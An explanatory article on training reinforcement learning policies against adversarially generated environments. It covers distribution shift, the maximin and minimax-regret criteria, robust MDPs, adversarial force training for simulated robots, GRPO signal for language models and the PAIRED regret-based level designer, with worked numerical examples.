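# Training reinforcement learning policies on adversarially generated environments and tasks

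## What is distribution shift, and what would it mean to be robust to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Developers train the policy in settings they can run many thousands of times, such as a physics simulator or a bank of mathematics questions with known answers. The mix of situations in deployment is rarely the same as in training. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can cause a policy with excellent training scores to fail badly.

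Two families of methods address this by focusing training on situations where the policy does badly. In one, an adversary (a process that searches for such situations) chooses or builds the training environments. In the other, developers sort the training tasks into groups beforehand, and training gives the most weight to the group on which the policy does worst. Both need a definition of "robust", and the best policy depends on which definition is used.

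### A maze with movable walls

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in a maze on a 15 × 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 free tiles. The agent observes a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and its own heading, and has to find a goal tile. The agent's start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks can go on any free tile. Here, a level is one complete choice of these positions, and the design space is the set of all levels that the adversary can choose or build. With all 50 blocks on separate tiles there are already more than 10<sup>47</sup> levels, so no training run will visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

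The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one attempt, usually with later rewards discounted. In this maze, an agent that reaches the goal at step *M* of *T* allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. If 250 steps are allowed, reaching the goal at step 50 earns 0.82 and reaching it at the last step earns 0.1.

Researchers usually model a single environment of this sort as a partially observable Markov decision process: a list of possible actions, observations and states, with rules for how they connect. Dennis and colleagues add one item to the list, a set Θ of free parameters, and call the result an underspecified process.

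In this process, *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. One function gives the observation for each state, another gives the reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state, the action and the parameters θ. For example, a wall at a given tile changes what happens when the agent steps forward. The underspecified process therefore describes a family of mazes, and each value of θ gives one level. The parameters may also vary from step to step. In a robot simulation, θ could be a series of pushes, one for each step, and the whole series is part of the level.

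The expected return of policy π on level θ is $U^{\theta}(\pi)$, and Λ is a distribution over levels, which gives each level's share of the mix. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) model distribution shift as a change from Λ<sub>train</sub> to Λ<sub>deploy</sub>, two distributions over the same set of levels.

### What an average conceals

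The standard way to train across many levels is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, and maximises the average return without using an adversary. Its weakness is that failing on a rare kind of level barely lowers the average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a certain kind of level makes up a share α of training, a policy that scores zero on every such level loses at most α from its average. When α is 0.01, total failure on those levels lowers the average by at most 0.01, and real training runs often stop further than that from the optimum.

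Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a policy that simply ran to the corner did nearly as well as one that looked for cheese. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the policies only on levels of that kind. Policies trained with domain randomization kept running to the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop policies from seeking the dish instead of the cheese. The safe proportion therefore varies, even among similar small grid worlds.

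Random sampling can also miss structured levels. Blocks scattered uniformly over a grid seldom form corridors, and Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained on such levels solved none of their trials on a hand-designed labyrinth and a hand-designed maze. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) drew instructions and levels independently, and most of the resulting pairs were impossible, such as an order to open a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained with domain randomization then solved almost no problems, even on average. That failure is visible in the average score, but the corner-running mouse is more worrying because its training score looks fine.

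### Three criteria for choosing a policy

Suppose an agent trains on three levels of the maze, with invented numbers. Level A, 90% of training, is an open room with the goal in its usual corner. Level B, 8% of training, is an open room with the goal somewhere else. In level C, the remaining 2%, the goal is so deep in the maze that even a perfect run uses up the allowed steps, so the best possible return is only 0.1.

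Policy 1 heads straight for the usual corner. Policy 2 looks around before it moves, which slows it a little on A but helps on B. It never finishes C. Policy 3 searches every passage in order. It is slow everywhere, but it reaches the goal on C.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | | | |
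| Best achievable return | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | | | |
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | **0.925** | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Policy 2 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.829 | 0 | **0.2** |
| Policy 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.394 | **0.1** | 0.6 |

Average return weights each level by its training share:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda_{\text{train}}}\left[U^{\theta}(\pi)\right]$$

Policy 1 wins, with 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.925. Its poor showing on B barely registers.

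Maximin return ignores the shares and looks only at each policy's worst level:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

The lowest returns are 0.05, 0 and 0.1, so policy 3 wins.

Minimax regret compares each return with what was possible on that level. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return, and the criterion selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

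$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} U^{\theta}(\pi') - U^{\theta}(\pi)\right]$$

Policy 1 has regrets of 0, 0.7 and 0.05 on the three levels. Policy 2 has 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1, and policy 3 has 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Their highest regrets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively, so policy 2 is best by worst-case regret.

If the shares of A and B are swapped in deployment, policy 1 drops from 0.925 to 0.351, below even the slow policy 3 at 0.394, while policy 2 drops only from 0.829 to 0.788. A policy's average regret under any mix of levels cannot exceed its largest regret on a single level, so policy 2 stays within 0.2 of the best achievable average for any mix of A, B and C. This is a precise sense in which a policy can be robust to distribution shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger version for agents that observe the whole level: a policy within ε of the minimax-regret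 optimum is within ε of the best possible return under every deployment distribution on the design space. An agent that observes only a 5 × 5 patch cannot always act optimally, so its bound loosens by the regret that no single policy can avoid.

Dennis and colleagues trace these criteria to decision theory, where they are rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Averaging with equal weights is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximin comes from Abraham Wald, and minimax regret comes from Leonard Savage.

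Each rule has awkward cases. Dennis and colleagues describe a choice between a policy that earns 0 on both of two levels and a policy that earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first, giving up 100 on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Their example against averaging compares a policy that earns 75 on each of five levels with five other policies, each of which earns 0 on a different level and 100 on the remaining four. Under equal weights, averaging prefers any of these five, which average 80, although each fails completely on one level. Changing the weights does not make averaging select the steady policy, because under any weighting at least one of the five averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its regret is 25 on every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level where it fails.

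A theorem supports that case. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap in returns between the two classes is wider than the spread within either class, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then any minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because the always-successful policy has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap.

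The last condition is hard to meet, and minimax regret looks less attractive when it isn't met. Policy 2 earns nothing on level C, which is acceptable under minimax regret because only 0.1 was available there. If C stood for a rare emergency, this would be a bad result, and the developer would have to correct it by adjusting the reward scale. Policy 2 also gives up about 0.1 of average return under the training shares, so robustness reduces performance when no shift occurs. Finally, calculating regret requires the best achievable return on each level, which nobody knows in advance for 10<sup>47</sup> mazes.

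Nobody can find the worst of that many levels either. A practical compromise, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used, is to sample a large set of test problems and report the solve rate on the worst α% of them. At α = 100 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case within the sample.

### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Maximin and minimax regret both describe a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, between a student (the policy in training) and an adversary that picks the level. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by changing alone. If the adversary's payoff is the student's regret in the table above, policy 2 against level B is an equilibrium. Switching policy would raise the student's regret from 0.2 to 0.7 or 0.6, and switching level would lower the adversary's payoff to 0.15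 or 0.1. If the adversary's payoff is instead the negative of the student's return, the equilibrium moves to policy 3 against level C. The choice of payoff therefore determines which level the adversary picks and which policy the student learns at equilibrium.

Often no single pair of choices is stable. Suppose that the goal lies down either the left or the right corridor and that the student has time to search only one. Whichever corridor the student always picks, the adversary does best to use the other. The stable solution is for both to randomise evenly, which gives the student a success rate of one half wherever the goal lies. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, compute such mixtures from a table of payoffs $m_{ij}$, the return of policy *i* on level *j*:

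$$p^{\star} = \arg\max_{p}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode, taking policy *i* with probability $p^{\star}_i$. The resulting guarantee covers only the levels in the table.

In a finite zero-sum game where players may randomise, the student's equilibrium strategy also has the best worst-case payoff, so researchers can aim for minimax regret by training two sides against each other. This result applies to the equilibrium, however, and Dennis and colleagues concede that learning with several agents may not converge to one.

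### Shift inside and outside the design space

The guarantees above cover every level in Θ and no others. In the cheese mazes, a deployment where the cheese usually lies away from the corner is a shift inside the design space, because the adversary could already generate every such level and only the proportions changed. A maze with sliding doors is a shift outside the design space, because no setting of the wall, start and goal positions produces a door. A policy may still perform well in mazes with doors, but minimax regret over Θ gives no reason to expect it.

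Even inside the design space, the promise rests on assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach the rare, revealing levels once they are identified, and that the reward signal is correct there. The second assumption seems easier to overlook. Developers write reward functions with ordinary cases in mind, and an adversary that keeps choosing odd levels will train the policy on whatever the reward function returns in them.

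Environments outside the training distribution are not necessarily harder than those inside it. Dennis and colleagues tested agents in two settings with block counts outside the training distribution, and in a four-room layout with a block count inside it but an arrangement that random placement would rarely produce. They expected the changed block counts to be easy, and all methods transferred well to them, although agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return did significantly worse with 50 blocks. The labyrinth and the maze, with their long winding routes, were far harder. In a separate experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the adversary applied extra torques to the joints during training, and the tests changed the robot's mass and friction. Success on such a test is evidence of transfer to these changes, which a theorem about torques could not have established.

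### Language models and GRPO

For a language model, the level is a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the policy is the model. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the return is the score of the finished answer, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A fixed pool of prompts corresponds to the fixed distribution in domain randomization, and the return is likewise averaged over it.

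Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* answers, scores them, and gives answer *i* the advantage

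$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes tokens more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative advantage, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. The "group" here is a set of answers to one prompt, which is different from a task group, a named subset of the training tasks. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of group and includes a remark distinguishing them.

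If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two are correct, the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and Panaganti and colleagues get the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator. Either way, the prompt contributes no reward gradient.

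Prompts that the policy answers correctly almost always or almost never also provide less training signal. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the spread of rewards within the group limits how large the gradient can be, and that this limit is highest when half the answers are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a bias that seems to have the opposite effect, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all answers agree. Both effects appear in the example. The lone correct answer gets a larger advantage than either correct answer in the even split, but the absolute advantages sum to about 3.5 in the uneven case and 4 in the even one.

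*DAPO* (2025) reports that as a model improves during training, the number of prompts whose sampled answers are all correct keeps rising, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch. It therefore samples extra prompts and discards those with an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. This saves computation but does not help the model learn from the prompts it always fails, and deployment may contain many of them. Giving those prompts more weight does not help either, because their gradient is zero. Sampling more answers per prompt might help. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, four attempts include a correct answer in about 4% of cases, and the 64 attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used include one in about 47%.

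## What should the adversary try to maximise?

The most direct objective for an adversary is to minimise the student's return, which corresponds to the maximin criterion. This works reasonably well when the adversary can only disturb a task that remains possible. It fails when the adversary designs the task, because the surest way to lower the student's return is to make success impossible. Rewarding the adversary for the student's regret removes that incentive, but regret is much harder to measure than return.

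### Planning against uncertain transition probabilities

A planner who knows every transition probability can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step and deriving each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In practice, people estimate the probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) point out in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies are very sensitive to errors in these estimates.

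Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each estimated distribution with a set of distributions. For state *s* and action *a*, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that the planner considers possible. The value of a policy is its lowest expected reward over all the distributions in these sets, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest such value. Researchers call this model a robust Markov decision process. Its solution follows a robust version of the Bellman equation, the backward recursion of dynamic programming:

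$$V_n(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\right]$$

Here $V_n(s)$ is the value of state *s* at step *n*. The inner minimum finds the worst distribution for each action, and the outer maximum picks the action whose worst case is best.

Suppose a robot can cross a wet ledge or take a slower detour. Crossing is worth 1, the detour 0.9, and a fall 0. If the estimated chance of a fall is 5% on the ledge and 1% on the detour, the expected values are 0.95 and 0.89, so ordinary planning selects the ledge. If the data are also consistent with chances of up to 15% and 2%, the worst-case expected values are 0.85 and 0.88, so robust planning selects the detour.

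The sets can come from statistical confidence regions, so that more data gives smaller sets and less cautious policies. Nilim and El Ghaoui bound each set by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Their robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion.

This efficiency depends on an assumption called rectangularity, under which nature, acting as the adversary, chooses separately for each state and action, so its choice in one place never limits its choices elsewhere or later. In reality, these choices are often linked. Suppose that the robot has to cross the ledge and then push a crate, and that the floor has either low or high friction throughout. With low friction, the robot crosses safely 80% of the time and always moves the crate. With high friction, it always crosses safely but moves the crate only 80% of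 the time. Either way, it completes both tasks 80% of the time. A rectangular model also allows low friction at the ledge and high friction at the crate, which lowers the success rate to 64%. The planner then guards against this combination even though it cannot occur.

Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption is not always appropriate, and Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that models that make it have a reputation for conservatism. But *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that without the assumption, the problem with general uncertainty sets is strongly NP-hard even when the sets are convex, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently.

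A weaker form, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but links its choices across the actions in that state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates separate choices for each state and action to games in which the players take turns, and s-rectangular sets to games in which both players move at once. The best policy in a simultaneous game may have to randomise, as in the example of the two corridors.

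Maze levels do not fit the rectangular model. A wall in a maze blocks the agent from every side and at every step, but a rectangular adversary could put the wall there when the agent approaches from the left and remove it when the agent comes from the right. Simulated robots pose a different problem because their states are continuous and no table can list them all. In both cases, researchers usually give up exact planning and train the adversary by reinforcement learning.

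### A learned adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) borrows from control theory the idea that an error in a simulator acts on the robot much like an unexpected force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference resembles an extra push against the robot's motion at each point of contact. A policy that withstands many forces should therefore withstand many simulator errors, without the developer having to list those errors.

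At each time step, the student and the adversary both observe the state. The student moves its joints with action $a^1_t$, and the adversary applies a force $a^2_t$. The student receives the reward *r* and the adversary receives −*r*. Writing μ for the student's policy and ν for the adversary's, the game is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

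Solving this exactly at every update would be too expensive, so Pinto and colleagues alternate between two phases:

1. They freeze the adversary, collect episodes, and update the student for several iterations to raise its return.
2. They freeze the student, collect new episodes, and update the adversary for several iterations to lower that return.

Training repeats both phases for a set number of rounds. The adversary has to keep learning because a student trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's particular pushes.

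The experiments used five simulated robots, with 50 training runs per task for each method. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization, but without disturbances. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method in a test without disturbances.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
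| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

With adversarial training, the best policy from 50 runs scored about 7% higher on the half-cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but very slightly lower on the swimmer and the hopper. The average over all 50 runs was higher on all four tasks, so the gain on the swimmer and the hopper must have come from fewer poor runs.

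The tests closer to the paper's purpose changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training. Adversarially trained policies kept more of their return than the baseline did as these values moved away from the training settings. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, these policies did better for most combinations of mass and friction. They also did better against a new adversary trained specifically to disturb them, which is less surprising because they had trained against similar adversaries.

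The learned pushes were easy to interpret. When the pendulum was tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pendulum upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pendulum from falling.

These experiments lack a natural control, a baseline trained with random pushes as strong as the adversary's. Their only baseline was trained without disturbances, so they do not separate the adversary's effect from the effect that random pushes might have had.

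The size of the permitted force also matters. Pinto and colleagues describe their goal as raising the average return over the worst fraction α of possible dynamics, and they use the force limit as a proxy for α. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. A higher limit concentrates training on worse cases, but the link to a particular α is informal. Very large forces make learning unstable, and an adversary with enough force can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

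### How such policies hold up under disturbance

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls adversarial training of this kind one of the most popular ways to handle uncertainty about the environment. It also covers related methods in which the adversary interferes with the student's actions, occasionally or at every step. Each method usually had its own tests, so the methods were hard to compare.

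*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with more than 60 tasks in robotics and control. It can disturb what the agent observes (including the reward), the action the agent sends, or the environment's dynamics and layout. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice, a change in the robot's body, or an outside change such as wind. It can act during both training and testing, or only during testing.

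Standard algorithms performed badly. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or the action in the half-cheetah task. The return of proximal policy optimization (PPO) fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the noise appeared only at test time. Soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, also got worse under disturbance.

Algorithms designed for robustness gave mixed results. OMPO, a method for handling changing dynamics, performed significantly worse when gravity and wind varied for a four-legged robot, and when torso and foot lengths varied for the hopper. In two robot-arm tasks, properties of the scene changed together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. RSC, which was designed for misleading correlations of this sort, gave steadier returns in these tasks than ATLA, which trains against a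 learned adversary that disturbs observations, and DBC, which learns a compact representation of the state. This ranking suggests that robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another.

These tests of robust algorithms applied the disturbance during training as well as testing, so they do not measure how well the policies handle a disturbance they were not trained on. The benchmark also did not include the force adversary of Pinto and colleagues. Most of its results are learning curves on one or two tasks per algorithm. They show that robust training was still unreliable in 2025, but they cover too few tasks to support a general ranking of the algorithms.

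One experiment used a language model as the adversary, which received the robot's state and reward and returned a slightly altered state for the robot to observe. Alterations between 0.2 and 0.8 in size lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise in the same range did, which is some evidence that chosen disturbances are harder to withstand than random ones. Gu and colleagues also found that a safe-learning algorithm called PCRPO did better with disturbance than without it on a walking task.

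### Why minimising return leads to unsolvable levels

In all these experiments, researchers can limit the disturbance by capping a force or the size of the noise. An adversary that builds mazes often has no comparable limit. Capping the number of wall blocks does not help much, because two blocks are enough to seal off a goal in a corner. The student then earns 0, the lowest possible return, so an adversary that minimises return gets its highest reward from an unsolvable maze.

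Unsolvable levels undermine the maximin criterion itself as well as the training. Suppose we add a level D, in which walls enclose the goal, to the three-level example from the previous section. Every policy earns 0 on D, so the lowest returns of policies 1, 2 and 3, which were 0.05, 0 and 0.1, are now all 0. Maximin ranked policy 3 first before, but now it ranks all three equally. In any design space where returns cannot be negative and at least one level is unsolvable, every policy is optimal under maximin for the same reason.

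Unsolvable levels also give the student nothing to learn from, like prompts that a language model always answers wrongly under GRPO.

Dennis and colleagues observed the effect in their mazes. They trained a designer to minimise the student's return and tracked the length of the shortest path through the mazes the student solved. These paths were about as long as those in mazes solved by students trained with domain randomization. This did not change when they drew designers and students from small populations as an approximation to an earlier method.

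The same problem occurred with the simulated hopper, where the adversary applied torques. The limit on these torques rose from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's own strength over 300 training iterations. After reaching full strength, an adversary that minimised return drove the student's return to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

A developer can try to prevent this by tuning the limit or by discarding levels on which returns are too low. Both require choosing a threshold, and the right one changes as the student improves. Discarding levels also wastes the computation used to generate and test them.

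### Regret as the payoff

If the adversary's payoff is the student's regret, its payoff on an unsolvable level such as D is 0, because the best achievable return and the student's return are both 0. Adding D leaves the largest regrets of the three policies at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, so policy 2 remains the best choice under minimax regret. Regret is also 0 on a level the student already solves perfectly, so the adversary's payoff is positive only on levels where some policy could do better than the student.

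Regret can also favour easier levels among those that the student fails. The maze reward is higher for faster runs. If 250 steps are allowed and the best policy needs 20 in one maze and 200 in another, the best achievable returns are 0.928 and 0.28. A student that fails both mazes gets a return of zero, so its regret equals the best achievable return in each, and the adversary scores higher by presenting the short maze. Once the student has learned to solve short mazes, the adversary has to find longer ones to produce any regret. Dennis and colleagues argue that this produces a curriculum in which levels get harder as the student improves.

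The curriculum depends on rewarding the agent for speed. If the reward were 1 for success at any step and 0 for failure, both mazes would have a regret of 1, and the designer would have no reason to start with the short one.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a general link between criteria for choosing policies and rules for choosing levels. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. If a ranking of deterministic policies in a finite problem respects total domination and treats policies with the same constant return as equal, then some rule for choosing levels reproduces it. The rule gives each policy its own distribution of levels and ranks policies by their average return on those distributions. Choosing such a criterion therefore amounts to choosing a rule for generating levels. The rule can still be hard to compute. The one that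 Dennis and colleagues construct for minimax regret requires the level on which a policy's regret is highest, which is hard to find.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a new maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks at once. The designer builds the levels, the protagonist is the student, and the antagonist plays the same levels as the student to estimate the best achievable return. The designer and the antagonist are both rewarded when the antagonist outperforms the student.

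One round of training has four steps:

1. The designer builds a level. In the maze it places the agent, the goal and the wall blocks one at a time, in that order. It sees the whole grid, and it also receives a fresh random vector so that it can produce different mazes.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
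4. The algorithm updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the student receives its negative.

With *K* attempts each, where $\tau^A_k$ and $\tau^P_k$ are the antagonist's and the student's *k*-th attempts on level θ, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}^{\,\theta} = \max_{k}\, U^{\theta}(\tau^A_k)\ -\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U^{\theta}(\tau^P_k)$$

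For example, if the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, and the student's are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Using the antagonist's best attempt makes sense in a maze, where nothing moves at random. One success shows that the maze is solvable, and repeating those moves would earn the same return. In an environment with random outcomes, the best attempt might be lucky, and the estimate could be too high.

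A practical variant of the fourth step trains only the designer on regret and trains the student and the antagonist on the environment's ordinary reward. Regret is a noisy reward for these two agents because it depends partly on the other agent's performance, which they cannot see. Dennis and colleagues found that both learned more complex behaviour from the ordinary reward. They still used agents trained on regret for their transfer tests, after checking different settings on a separate set of mazes.

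### Why an equilibrium gives a minimax-regret policy

The main theoretical result about PAIRED applies once training has settled. If the student, the antagonist and the designer are in a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and the designer could not do better even by changing their strategies together, then the student has a minimax-regret policy. The proof takes three steps.

The first step of the argument is to treat the antagonist and the designer as a single player who chooses both a level and a policy for playing it. That player's payoff is the antagonist's return minus the student's, and the student's payoff is the negative of this, so the three-way contest becomes a two-player zero-sum game.

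At equilibrium the student therefore has the best worst-case payoff, which means that its policy $\pi^P$ satisfies

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta,\,\pi^A}\ \left[U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi)\right]$$

Finally, the maximum ranges over every antagonist policy $\pi^A$, so the first term becomes the best achievable return on each level. The expression in brackets is then the student's true regret, and the formula defines minimax regret.

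The condition that the antagonist and the designer act together is essential. Suppose the goal is either on the left or on the right, and both agents have learned to go right. The designer puts the goal on the right, both agents succeed, and the estimated regret is 0. If the designer alone moves the goal to the left, both agents fail and the regret is still 0. If the antagonist alone switches to going left, it fails while the student succeeds. If the student alone switches, it fails while the antagonist succeeds. No one can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the student fails whenever the goal is on the left. The designer and the antagonist can expose this weakness only by changing together, with the designer moving the goal to the left and the antagonist going left.

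Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for equilibria without this coordination. It guarantees that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, so its usefulness depends entirely on how good the antagonist is. In the example, the guarantee holds but doesn't help, because the antagonist also fails on the left.

### The maze and hopper experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a version that had the same designer and student but no antagonist, in which the designer minimised the student's return. PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short paths and gradually became more complex during training. Its students then solved mazes with longer paths than students trained by either other method did.

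The transfer tests included the hand-designed labyrinth and maze mentioned earlier. Each method produced five independently trained students, and each student made ten attempts per maze.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | Return-minimising designer | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

PAIRED also had a large advantage in a layout of 16 connected rooms. These results were a clear improvement over the alternatives and established regret as a payoff for level designers. But the students still failed most of the time on both mazes in the table, and with 50 attempts per method, a success rate of 18% is nine successes.

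The tests were also not entirely independent of the training settings, which Dennis and colleagues chose by checking performance on validation environments that included a different labyrinth and a different maze. They chose the return-minimising designer's settings the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair, but the success rates come from settings chosen using similar tests.

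In the hopper experiment, the PAIRED adversary lowered the student's return without driving it to zero, even after the torque limit had reached its maximum. Students trained against it then coped better with changes to mass and friction than students trained against the return-minimising adversary. The experiment deliberately left the adversary's strength untuned, so it shows that regret can reduce the need for careful tuning, but not whether PAIRED would beat a return-minimising adversary with a well-chosen torque limit.

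### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem holds only at equilibrium. Training may not reach one, because three networks learn at the same time and each update changes the problem for the other two. The maze experiments measured level complexity and success on new levels, neither of which shows how close the networks came to an equilibrium. The transfer results are evidence that PAIRED can be useful in practice, but they do not show that any trained student had a minimax-regret policy.

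The antagonist also has to be close to optimal on the levels that matter. For expected returns on a single level θ, the quantity that PAIRED tries to measure breaks down as follows:

$$U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P) = \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P) - \text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^A)$$

PAIRED underestimates the student's regret when the antagonist has regret of its own. If both agents fail in the same way, the difference between their returns is 0, the same as on a level that is unsolvable or already mastered. PAIRED therefore removes the reward for impossible levels, but it also gives no reward for possible levels that neither agent can solve yet.

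This matters most at the start of training, when both agents are weak. Dennis and colleagues tried an alternative designer that chose the contents of the grid tile by tile. The paths its students solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspect the untrained tile-by-tile designer produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the designer received no regret signal to learn from. If so, PAIRED needs a designer whose random first attempts include some solvable levels.

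Dennis and colleagues also tried to strengthen the antagonist. One version used a population of agents and measured regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average. Another trained two agents and treated whichever was currently better as the antagonist. On the difficult transfer mazes, both versions did better than domain randomization and the return-minimising designer, but worse than the original method. In both, the role of antagonist passes from one agent to another, which makes it harder for the antagonist and the designer to coordinate. They take the weaker results as a sign that coordination matters in practice as well as in the proof, although they tested these versions only in mazes. Later methods store and replay levels, and sometimes edit them, instead of training an antagonist, so they need a different estimate of regret.

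## How are hard environments found and generated?

PAIRED's learned designer proved to be the weakest part of the method. In 2021 and 2022, simpler procedures outperformed it. They generate levels at random or make small random changes to old ones, estimate the student's regret on each, and train the student on the levels with high estimates.

### Why a learned designer is hard to train

In the maze, a designer with a budget of 25 blocks chooses among 169 tiles 27 times, once for each block, once for the agent and once for the goal. It then receives a single reward, the estimated regret, which doesn't show which choices made the maze hard. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, add that a maze that produced high regret earlier may produce none once the agents have improved. The designer changes only through gradient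 updates and therefore lags behind the agents, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*.

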